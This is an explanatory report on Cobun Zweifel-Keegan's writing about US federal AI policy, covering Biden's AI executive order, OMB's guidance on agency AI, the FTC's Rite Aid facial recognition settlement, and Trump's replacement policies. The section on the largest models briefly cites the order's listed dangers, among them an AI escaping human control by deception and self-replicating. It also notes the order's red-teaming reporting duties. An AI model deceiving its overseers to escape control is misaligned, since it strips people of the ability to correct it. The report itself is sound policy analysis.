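# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan on federal AI policy and the FTC's enforcement on AI

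## What did Zweifel-Keegan see in Biden's AI order and the budget office's guidance?

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan is the managing director in Washington, D.C., of the IAPP, the professional association for privacy and AI governance. AI governance means deciding which AI systems an organization uses, testing them and taking responsibility for what those systems do. Since 2022 he has written "A view from DC", a column that explains federal policy to the people who have to comply with it. Much of it now covers what the White House orders agencies to do about AI and how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responds to companies whose AI harms consumers.

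Zweifel-Keegan came to AI policy from privacy self-regulation. According to his IAPP biography, he was deputy director of privacy initiatives at BBB National Programs, which runs accountability programs for US businesses. There he worked on Privacy Shield and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which companies join voluntarily but must then follow. Earlier, as a research fellow at the IAPP, he studied how common privacy norms spread around the world as the profession of privacy officers grew, and he wrote a book chapter on it with the association's president, J. Trevor Hughes. He read President Biden's AI policy in a similar way, expecting norms to spread through professionals and their habits, well beyond what any law required.

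The IAPP describes itself as policy neutral and labels his column as opinion. But it trains and certifies AI governance professionals, so it has a stake in his prediction that their field would grow.

### Who makes the rules

The United States has no general AI statute. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still urging Congress to write one in July 2026, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. Federal policy has therefore come mostly from presidents and from agencies applying older laws to AI.

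An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds the federal agencies it addresses. A later president can revoke it. It cannot provide new money, and it applies to private companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, did not bind independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC, which presidents by custom did not direct. On risks to critical infrastructure, for instance, Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators to act "as they deem appropriate".

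The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and sets rules for how other agencies buy and use technology. Zweifel-Keegan called it "the most powerful agency that most people have never encountered".

The FTC protects consumers and competition. Its main tool against misuse of AI is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The two words have separate tests:

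- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.
- A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

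A company that advertises an accuracy rate it never measured risks a deception case. An unfairness case doesn't require a false claim, so it suits AI that people never chose to deal with, such as the facial recognition cameras in the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

Most such cases end in a consent order from the commission or a court. The company accepts binding terms, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The commission's own orders typically last twenty years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek civil penalties from one that breaks an order.

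### The duties on the largest models

Zweifel-Keegan had been following the White House's plans for some weeks before Biden signed the order. His column of 22 September 2023 was titled "White House preps a 'bridge' to AI regulation", and another that autumn was titled "Sectoral rules make US AI governance policy leader". In his IAPP column the week of the order, he wrote that Biden had started so many projects at once that their effects would take time to understand.

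He counted the duties on "dual-use foundation models" among the order's most dramatic parts. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, defines these as models that are trained on broad data, work in many contexts, and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that block users from such abilities.

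Biden instructed the secretary of commerce to impose duties on developers within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents some power over private industry for the national defense. Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to, would have to report their training plans, their protection against theft and sabotage, and who held the finished model's parameters. They would also have to report the results of red-teaming, which means structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it.

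Zweifel-Keegan slightly overstated the order when he told readers that companies would have to subject their models to red-team tests. The text required companies to report the results of tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which had not yet written that guidance. Until it did, a company had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers that included biological weapons and self-replication. On a plain reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

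He also remarked that the definition of these models was so narrow that current systems were "likely excluded". The definition alone cannot settle this, since it gives no number for "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, but the order's interim reporting threshold is numerical. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

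The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. So Zweifel-Keegan was probably right about the models then on the market. But the duty also covered planned training and companies that intended to build such models, so a laboratory preparing a much larger model could have to report even if nothing it had released came near the threshold.

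He added that the requirement would become important as AI advanced. That seems to assume that more capable models would take more computing power to train. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That year, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) himself wrote in *A view from DC* that the computing power behind a model "is not neatly correlated with its capabilities".

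### The rules for ordinary government AI

The column's main claim was about the draft memo OMB published on 1 November 2023 on how federal agencies should manage their own use of AI. Zweifel-Keegan granted that the duties on the most advanced systems "may be the most exciting", but he thought the broad governance rules "likely to have an even greater impact on future norms and best practices".

Zweifel-Keegan described the draft's requirements as a "laundry list" of practices that were already emerging in AI governance. He expected the government's adoption of them to settle what people would regard as normal care, even though the draft bound only agencies. It expressly did not cover the rules that agencies make for other people's AI, and no private company would break the law by ignoring it.

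OMB's then director, Shalanda Young, issued the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave agencies some duties regardless of the kind of AI they used. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days of the final memo, someone senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's top leadership. It also had to publish a compliance plan and an annual inventory of its AI uses, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publish inventories. The largest agencies also needed a governance board chaired by the deputy secretary. The draft covered the AI that independent regulators such as the FTC used themselves, although the order itself did not bind those regulators.

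The draft set heavier duties for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI and listed purposes for each. AI that controlled or meaningfully influenced dams, power grids or the movement of vehicles was presumed to be safety-impacting, and AI used in policing, hiring, lending or immigration decisions was presumed to be rights-impacting. An agency's chief AI officer could overrule the presumption for a particular system, but only with a documented risk assessment of that system, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Agencies had until 1 August 2024 to adopt minimum practices for all such AI. After that, they had to stop using any system that did not meet them.

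Suppose an agency wants software to screen claims for disability benefits. The software scores each claim for eligibility and flags some as possible fraud. Both functions are on the draft's list for rights-impacting AI, so the agency would have to take these steps before putting it to use:

1. Write an impact assessment. This sets out what the software is for, what gain the agency expects (shorter waits, say), whom it could harm, and where its data came from and how good they are. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use it.
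2. Test the software in conditions as close as possible to real claims work.
3. Have an office that took no direct part in building the software review the assessment and the test results.
4. Check whether the software performs significantly worse for some demographic groups, and consult the people it will affect. If the agency cannot adequately reduce a harmful disparity, it should not use the software.

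Once the software was running, the agency would have to monitor it, with a human review at least once a year. It would also have to train the staff who read the scores, partly to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine produced it. When the software meaningfully influenced the denial of a claim, the agency would have to notify the claimant, where practicable, and provide a way to get in touch. If the claimant contested the result, a person would have to consider the case in a timely way and possibly provide a remedy. Claimants could also opt out of the AI and use a human alternative, where practicable.

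An agency using AI to run a dam would have to do the assessment, testing, independent review, monitoring and training. It would not have to take the fourth step or offer individual notices, appeals and opt-outs, which the draft required only for AI that affects rights.

Zweifel-Keegan's summary of these practices follows the draft closely but does not mention the ways agencies could avoid them, so readers of the column alone would have thought the scheme stricter than it was. The chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a given system by finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The benefits agency would not have to explain a denial, since the draft only "strongly encouraged" explanations. The agency could also argue that letting people opt out of a fraud check is not practicable.

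The benefits example also shows how the draft could affect a private company. If the agency bought its software, it would need the seller's help with the impact assessment. If it could not access the underlying data, it had to get a sufficient description of them from the provider. A vendor that wanted federal customers would have to keep records it might not otherwise have kept, and it could then show them to its other customers. This seems more reliable than the government's example alone, though it works only on companies that sell to the government.

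Like Zweifel-Keegan, the World Privacy Forum expected the guidance to have wider influence. After OMB finished the memo, the Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use* predicted that the minimum practices would probably "become important touch points in regulatory discussions" in the United States and elsewhere. But the guidance can set an example only if agencies follow it, and they had a poor record of meeting earlier federal requirements on AI. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2023 study whose researchers could verify the completion of fewer than 40 percent of the required actions. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish the inventories that Zweifel-Keegan hoped "could serve as a model for transparency".

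### What the final memo changed

Zweifel-Keegan noted that OMB does not usually ask for public comment on its instructions to other agencies. He guessed that the office wanted to lead by example, and told his readers they had until 5 December to comment. OMB received 208 submissions and issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), issued with the memo, explains which suggestions it accepted and refused.

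M-24-10 kept the structure of chief AI officers, inventories and two categories of AI. Langevin's comparison of the Biden and Trump memos confirms that M-24-10 also kept impact assessments, testing and independent evaluation for both categories, as well as notice, human consideration, remedies and opt-outs for rights-impacting AI.

The final memo gave agencies four more months, and *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the new deadline as 1 December 2024. OMB added some purposes to the lists of presumed uses, removed others, and moved the lists to an appendix where it could update them more easily. It also changed the exclusions from the minimum practices. The draft had exempted AI that an agency was only evaluating for purchase, AI it was examining because the provider was the target of an enforcement action, and research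 and development. According to the National Law Review, the final memo had two exclusions, one for AI being evaluated for purchase and one for AI used solely to meet the memo's own risk management requirements.

For the benefits example, the most important change was to waivers. Commenters had complained that chief AI officers had too much discretion. OMB kept the waivers but required the officers to certify every year that each one was still valid, and to publish a summary of each with its justification. An agency that waived the requirement to notify claimants would therefore have to disclose that publicly. The final guidance also added a requirement that agencies share custom-developed AI code, including models, with the rest of government and the public, subject to exceptions.

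OMB turned down several larger ideas. Some commenters wanted tiered risk levels like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB answered that its own approach was more streamlined and that risk depends heavily on context. Others wanted it to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had "multiple methods for conducting oversight", but it did not commit to that or to any other particular penalty for an agency that ignored the memo. This was a weak point for anyone who hoped that federal practice would set the standard for everyone else.

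### The advice to business

The IAPP published a longer guide for companies, *Implications of the AI executive order for business* (2023), in the same month as the column. Zweifel-Keegan's IAPP page lists it among his contributions, but it is an association document and its views are not his alone.

The guide said the order "offers only limited new requirements that apply today". The IAPP expected it to affect most companies directly through procurement and indirectly through standards. It advised businesses that sell AI to the government to prepare to meet the standards their customers now had to meet. Biden had also given NIST much new guidance to write, and the IAPP thought it likely that future federal guidance and any rules for particular sectors would align with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. This would affect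 even companies with no federal customers by changing what others considered reasonable. The IAPP thought a single general AI law unlikely and expected rules for particular sectors and uses, such as hiring, health care and education.

Its practical suggestions resembled the OMB draft, scaled down for a company. It advised companies to put a person or group in charge of AI, write policies, track AI and its data from start to finish, and test and audit systems. It also advised them to train their staff, and recommended the IAPP's own course. Zweifel-Keegan had ended his column by predicting that what AI governance professionals built over the next few years would shape their field for decades. The prediction was natural for someone who had studied how the privacy profession spread its norms, and it was also good for his employer's business. He continued to compare government and industry in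 an early 2024 column titled "Can the private sector catch up with government privacy assessments?"

The IAPP guide was more guarded about how long the policy would last. It cautioned that an executive order lacks the enforcement that comes with a law, so "changes in direction could occur along with changes in administration". The president also could not authorize new funding for the work, and tight budgets might delay it. The IAPP still expected the order's impact to last for years, even if agencies missed their deadlines. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and OMB replaced M-24-10 that April.

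## What did he think companies should learn from the Rite Aid case?

Section 5 is part of a statute, so a president cannot revoke it the way Trump revoked Biden's order. On 19 December 2023, seven weeks after Biden signed that order, the FTC acted against Rite Aid under Section 5 over its use of facial recognition to deter shoplifting. In *Biased AI systems face the music*, Zweifel-Keegan called this the agency's first major case on AI bias. He treated the settlement as a guide for any company whose AI could harm people and expected many more cases like it.

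### How the cameras worked

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court has tested the allegations in the FTC's (2023) complaint. In its press release, the FTC said the company had used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Rite Aid had used it "since 2021", which gets the start date wrong and suggests that the company was still using it.

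The system depended on a watchlist. Rite Aid and its two vendors enrolled people the company suspected of crimes in its stores, as well as people named in police alerts. Many of the pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their images indefinitely.

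Cameras then captured customers' faces as they came in. The software compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for how likely it was that two images showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed. Rite Aid told them to check by calling out the person's name, but by July 2020 most watchlist entries had no name.

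According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked either vendor for evidence that the technology was accurate, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company had rules for picture quality, such as even lighting and no glasses, but often ignored them. Staff training lasted an hour or two at most and mostly covered how to use the app and website.

In one bad case, employees in the Bronx enrolled a picture on 16 May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. That was nearly 5 percent of all alerts in the period, so the system must have produced more than 20,000. Nobody knows how many were wrong, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, though they logged thousands of false matches.

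Employees acting on such matches followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their children or coworkers, and sent some away without their medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl, and they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC alleged that the harm fell more heavily on women and on Black, Asian and Latino customers. Part of its evidence was the location of the cameras. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The evidence on accuracy was less direct, because the FTC gave no error rates by race or sex and Rite Aid had never measured them. But alerts with low confidence scores were more likely to be false, and alerts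 were significantly more likely to score low in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, or when the watchlist entry had a typically feminine name. For Latino customers, the complaint's only specific evidence is that stores in their neighborhoods were more likely to have the cameras.

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which it said concerned a pilot program in "a limited number of stores". Both sides may be right about the number of stores. The FTC described one picture that set off alerts in over 130 stores, a majority of those with the technology, so probably fewer than 300 stores had it at that point. The chain had more than 2,000 stores when Zweifel-Keegan wrote. "Pilot" is harder to accept, because the system ran for almost eight years and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had expanded it after an initial pilot.

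### What the order required

The order bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or on its online retail platforms. Zweifel-Keegan explained that if the company resumed using the technology afterwards, it would have to follow a detailed governance program. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also requires the program for automated surveillance that uses other biometric information, such as a person's voice or gait. The ban does not apply to those systems, so Rite Aid would need the program for them even during those five years.

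His list of expected practices mostly matches the text of the order, with some differences in detail:

| Practice | Zweifel-Keegan's account | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | In writing, before deployment | In writing, before deployment and at least every 12 months after it |
| Accuracy testing | Before deployment and at least yearly | The same, under realistic conditions, with a measurement of differences between demographic groups |
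| Operator training | At least yearly | The same, including how automation bias affects people's judgment |
| Image quality | Written standards | Written standards, plus a monthly check of the watchlist to remove any image linked to two or more wrong results |
| Retention | Limits, with no figure given | Five years at most, unless the law requires longer or the person consents |
| Notice | To people the company enrolls or acts against | The same, with exceptions for safety and the nature of the incident |
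| Complaints | A substantive answer within 30 days | Confirmation within 7 days, then an answer within 30 days of that |

A customer could therefore wait up to 37 days for an answer. Zweifel-Keegan also listed "a review of standard industry practice" as part of the risk assessment, but it is not among the twelve items in the commission's order.

His article leaves out two of the strongest terms. Rite Aid must not use a system unless it has competent and reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. It must also stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm customers and it cannot promptly fix the problem. Without these limits, a company could document every risk and still keep using the system.

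He also left out the deletion requirement, which gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the photos and videos it had collected through facial recognition, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. Lawyers elsewhere gave this more attention. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Groundbreaking Action Against Rite Aid for Unfair Use of AI* described it as one of a series of such FTC remedies. Winters (2024), in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, written for the advocacy group EPIC, explained that the FTC requires deletion because a business should not keep profiting from models it built with illegally obtained data. A company that trains its own AI could lose far more from deleting its models than from a year of paperwork.

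Rite Aid paid no money. The FTC could have sought penalties because it also accused the company of breaking a 2010 order on data security. WilmerHale presumed that the FTC chose not to because Rite Aid was bankrupt.

### Whether the order is in force

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy on 15 October 2023, two months before the settlement. The FTC said that the order would take effect only after the bankruptcy court and the federal district court approved it and the commission modified its 2010 order. The law firm Steptoe reported that final approval was on hold while the parties went to the bankruptcy court.

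The FTC's records are inconsistent about the order's status. In January 2026, the FTC's page for the court case still listed the case as pending and called the order "proposed", but its page for the administrative case describes the order as binding.

Rite Aid left bankruptcy in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The order also covers successors, but Rite Aid itself will probably never run the program that Zweifel-Keegan carefully set out. The program is now useful mainly as an example to other companies.

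### Which companies should follow it

Zweifel-Keegan expected the lessons to apply "in concentric rings", with retailers that use facial recognition at the center. He told them to study the order closely and, at a minimum, to tell customers about the cameras. This is prudent, but a lack of disclosure was not among the five failures the FTC listed when it explained why Rite Aid's conduct was unfair. Those concerned risk assessment, accuracy testing, image quality, staff training and monitoring of results. The FTC did allege that Rite Aid had told employees to keep the technology secret, but telling customers about it would not have corrected the false matches.

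His lessons also extended to every company that uses biometrics. Here he relied on a policy statement that the FTC issued on 18 May 2023 to explain how it reads the law. Hunton's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5* reports that the FTC warned of bias and of risks to privacy and data security, and gave examples of practices it might examine under Section 5. Such statements do not have the force of law, according to Steptoe's *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork*.

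Zweifel-Keegan warned that the policy statement defined biometric information broadly enough to cover systems that might seem mundane. The definition in the Rite Aid order is similarly broad and includes typing patterns. It would cover the data of a shop that studies how its online customers type in order to detect fraud, even if the shop has no cameras. Rite Aid had turned its cameras off almost three years before the policy statement, so the FTC evidently thought Section 5 already covered Rite Aid's conduct.

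At their broadest, the lessons of the case cover any AI system with foreseeable risks of harm to consumers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* read the case as broadly and found guidance in it for hiring, advertising and pricing. Some of the order's requirements are useful for other systems. For example, an employer that buys software to rank job applicants can test it for differences between groups, and can require the vendor to provide the information needed for a risk assessment. But the requirement to clean a watchlist each month would not apply, because the software has no watchlist. The unfairness test also requires substantial injury, so a poor film recommendation would not qualify. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the order overlapped with OMB's draft guidance for federal agencies. That overlap makes the shared practices a safer guide than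 the terms that appear only in Rite Aid's order.

### A common law made of settlements

Zweifel-Keegan ended by predicting that people would probably look back on the case as "the first foray into a common law of AI governance". Common law is law that judges develop case by case, following earlier decisions. He was extending an idea from privacy law that Solove and Hartzog had set out in detail in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014).

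The two law professors began with the fact that the FTC had become the main privacy regulator in the United States even though there were hardly any court decisions on its privacy cases, since nearly all of them had ended in settlements. The agency also couldn't easily write general rules under Section 5, because the procedure was so burdensome. Lawyers they cite counted 32 years without the FTC using it. So the agency signaled what it expected through settlements, which it published and kept fairly consistent. Privacy lawyers advised clients as if these settlements were precedents. Joel Winston, a former FTC official who had moved to private practice, told the professors he was surprised to find lawyers there analyzing "literally every word of the complaint and order".

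Solove and Hartzog accepted that the comparison had limits, because settlements do not formally bind anyone else and companies may sign them to avoid publicity even when they could have won in court. Zweifel-Keegan likewise wrote that FTC orders are "only binding for the subject company".

Critics think these limits invalidate the FTC's approach. Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, argues that the FTC's approach to data security lacks features that common law needs to produce legitimate rules, and that it raises due process and jurisdictional problems. He proposed that the FTC instead treat the lack of a data security policy as itself an unfair practice. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security*, adds that the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that the resulting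 law probably differs too. Courts have had few chances to correct that law because companies had settled all but one of the FTC's unfairness cases over data breaches, according to Becker (2020) in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*.

*The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (Sperry, 2020) describes how the FTC lost a case against the company LabMD when a federal appeals court found the agency's data security order too vague, after which the FTC promised more specific orders. The Rite Aid order is specific, which helps Rite Aid but can mislead other companies, because a settlement may demand more than the law does. Section 5, for example, does not require monthly watchlist checks or set a seven-day deadline for acknowledging complaints. The complaint is a better guide to what the FTC considers illegal. Zweifel-Keegan drew his list of practices from the order, which shows what the FTC might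 demand of a company it catches.

The reply to Hurwitz is that companies follow such orders whatever their legal status. The response to Rite Aid partly supports this. Several large law firms published detailed readings within weeks, and WilmerHale suggested using part of the order as a "compliance checklist". Solove and Hartzog said the system worked this way. The firms' publications show that lawyers were passing on the order's lessons, but not that retailers changed how they used cameras. "Common law" seems a fair description of how lawyers treat FTC settlements, but a poor one of the settlements' authority, which no court has confirmed for AI bias.

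### The first of many?

A common law also needs more than one case, and Zweifel-Keegan thought Rite Aid's would "likely be the first of many AI bias enforcements from the FTC". At first the agency seemed to want more such cases. Alvaro Bedoya, then one of its commissioners, had called the order a "strong baseline" for algorithmic fairness programs. In *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), he complained that the settlement had received too little attention. That July, his *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) still named fairness in algorithmic decisions as one of four areas of the FTC's work to highlight for Congress.

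In December 2024, the FTC brought a second case, accusing IntelliVision Technologies of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without competent and reliable testing. But this case was about deceptive advertising by a seller, which IntelliVision could have avoided by saying nothing about bias. Rite Aid's alleged offense was using an untested system on its customers. One case of a different kind in the following year is weak support for "many", and it added little to the duties of companies that deploy AI.

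## What changed, in his account, when Trump replaced Biden's AI policy?

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was part of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and put no AI policy in their place. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also started a review of what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and gave White House officials 180 days to write an action plan. OMB replaced its AI memos on 3 April, and the White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July.

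Zweifel-Keegan analyzed the plan for the IAPP with Stephanie Forbes, then a summer fellow there. They described the two January orders as a single order signed on Trump's first day. The error does not affect their argument, but readers relying on it would count the 180 days from the wrong date.

### What OMB kept

OMB's memo M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its companion, M-25-22, covers how they buy it and replaced guidance from September 2024. The law firm Covington, in *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), rightly described a "significant and rapid shift in federal AI policy objectives", but the rules for agencies changed less.

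Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI. M-25-21 merges the "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" categories of M-24-10 into one, "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these systems, and they must stop using any that fall short unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

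An agency that wants software to screen disability claims would still have to take most of the steps in M-24-10, including the impact assessment and staff training, and claimants could still ask a person to review an unfavorable decision. But OMB dropped the separate duties to look for disparities between demographic groups, to notify claimants when AI influenced a denial, and to let them opt out. An agency that uses AI to run a dam never had those three duties, so less changed for it.

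### Whose wishes the Action Plan granted

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public what the plan should contain, and received about 10,000 comments. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan focused on the 755 that came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organizations. They then sorted the ideas in the 28-page plan into those that matched common requests and those that seemed to come from the administration itself.

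Many organizations had asked for AI education and retraining, and for more electricity and data centers. The plan promised both, and it went further than commenters had on data centers by proposing faster permits and weaker environmental rules. Commenters often praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The White House gave NIST many tasks, including revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that NIST had to do this work after cuts to its staff and budget.

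The plan made action against "woke AI" a top priority, though few organizations had asked for it. It also went further than the comments did on chip manufacturing, export controls and the Defense Department's role. Congress had just refused to put a moratorium on state AI rules into a budget bill, and the plan added another way to discourage such rules. Under the plan, agencies that fund AI projects should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan could not tell whether this would apply to any existing program, but they thought it could serve as a warning to state legislators.

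They found three common requests missing from the plan:

- **Copyright.** Numerous organizations and nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals had raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Trump discussed it in his speech announcing the plan, but the plan does not mention it.
- **Privacy.** Commenters had often asked for a national privacy law that would displace state laws.
- **Guardrails for high-risk uses.** Many wanted rules that grow stricter with risk, somewhat like the European Union's. The plan offered only research and evaluation.

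The sorting is useful, but the analysis does not count the comments on each theme, so readers cannot check how common a "common" request was. A match between a comment and the plan also does not show that the comment had any influence, since the administration already wanted more data centers. The plan's omissions are more informative, because on copyright the White House had thousands of comments and chose not to answer.

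### Advice and orders

Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan called the plan "an advisory document without force of law". Alongside it, Trump signed three executive orders on permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in government. Those orders do bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power.

The last of these, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), shows the distinction in practice. In it, Trump wrote that ideological biases built into models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also required OMB to explain how to check this, which OMB did in December. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against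 "woke" AI* (2025), the guidance resembled ordinary rules for high-risk contracts, and the word "woke" appeared only in the title of Trump's order. Neither document imposes duties on developers that don't sell to the government.

The legal distinction is right, but it understates the plan's force, because agency heads whom the president can fire have good reason to follow his advice. In 2025 it was still unclear whether the president could fire FTC commissioners.

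### Who directs the FTC

The plan told the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether state AI rules interfered with its work, and it called for a review of the FTC's earlier cases. Both are independent agencies, and in July 2025 Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan called their inclusion "surprising". In December, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* that it "should no longer be a shock" for the White House to order particular policies from "its FTC". Earlier presidents had avoided this, he added, "unless you count strong hints". Biden's order gave one such hint when it "encouraged" the FTC to consider using its existing powers on AI.

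Zweifel-Keegan attributed the change to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Trump had already acted on this theory in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review, and in March, when he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

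The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reports that Slaughter's termination letter gave none of these reasons and said only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. She sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection. That September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case, as the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reported.

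On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. The decision does not apply to every agency. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that the court ruled against him in a companion case about the Federal Reserve.

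The ruling gave a legal basis to what Zweifel-Keegan had described as already a fact. Lawyers at Weil noted that the White House had significant influence over the FTC's agenda even before the ruling. They thought the old protection may mainly have given a voice to commissioners from the party out of power. But controlling the commissioners gives a president no new power over the states, because the FTC can still do only what Congress has authorized.

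### The December order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state regulation of AI. At the signing he said developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also required the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

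David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and crypto, defended the policy in a post on X that month. He argued that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third for customers everywhere, so AI is interstate commerce and a matter for the federal government. He also argued that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on small companies. According to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, Sacks said the administration would not target safety-critical rules.

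The argument about deception is narrower. If a state makes a company alter a truthful answer, and the company presents the altered answer as its best one, the company misleads its users. Federal law forbids that, and a state cannot require what federal law forbids. This is sound constitutional law. The dispute is over whether any state law requires such deception, and whether the FTC can settle the matter by issuing a statement.

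Zweifel-Keegan asked what the FTC could do about any state laws that qualified, leaving aside which ones might. He wrote that the FTC Act generally does not preempt state law. Congress left room for the states, and their own consumer protection statutes, often called "Little FTC Acts", have operated alongside the federal act largely without conflict.

The FTC can displace a state law by issuing a trade regulation rule, a binding rule against a specific widespread practice. His example was the Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s, which banned certain harsh ways of collecting debts. Creditors sued because some states expressly allowed the same tactics. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule because the agency had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted. Courts have not let the agency displace all state law in a field.

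Trump asked the FTC for a policy statement rather than a rule, and Zweifel-Keegan guessed that one reason was that rules take about seven years. A policy statement is nonbinding and "could not create new preemptive effect". At most, the FTC could describe preemption that the statute already caused. Because the statute's ban on deception is so general, he expected the government to have "an uphill battle" if it tried to block a state law on that basis.

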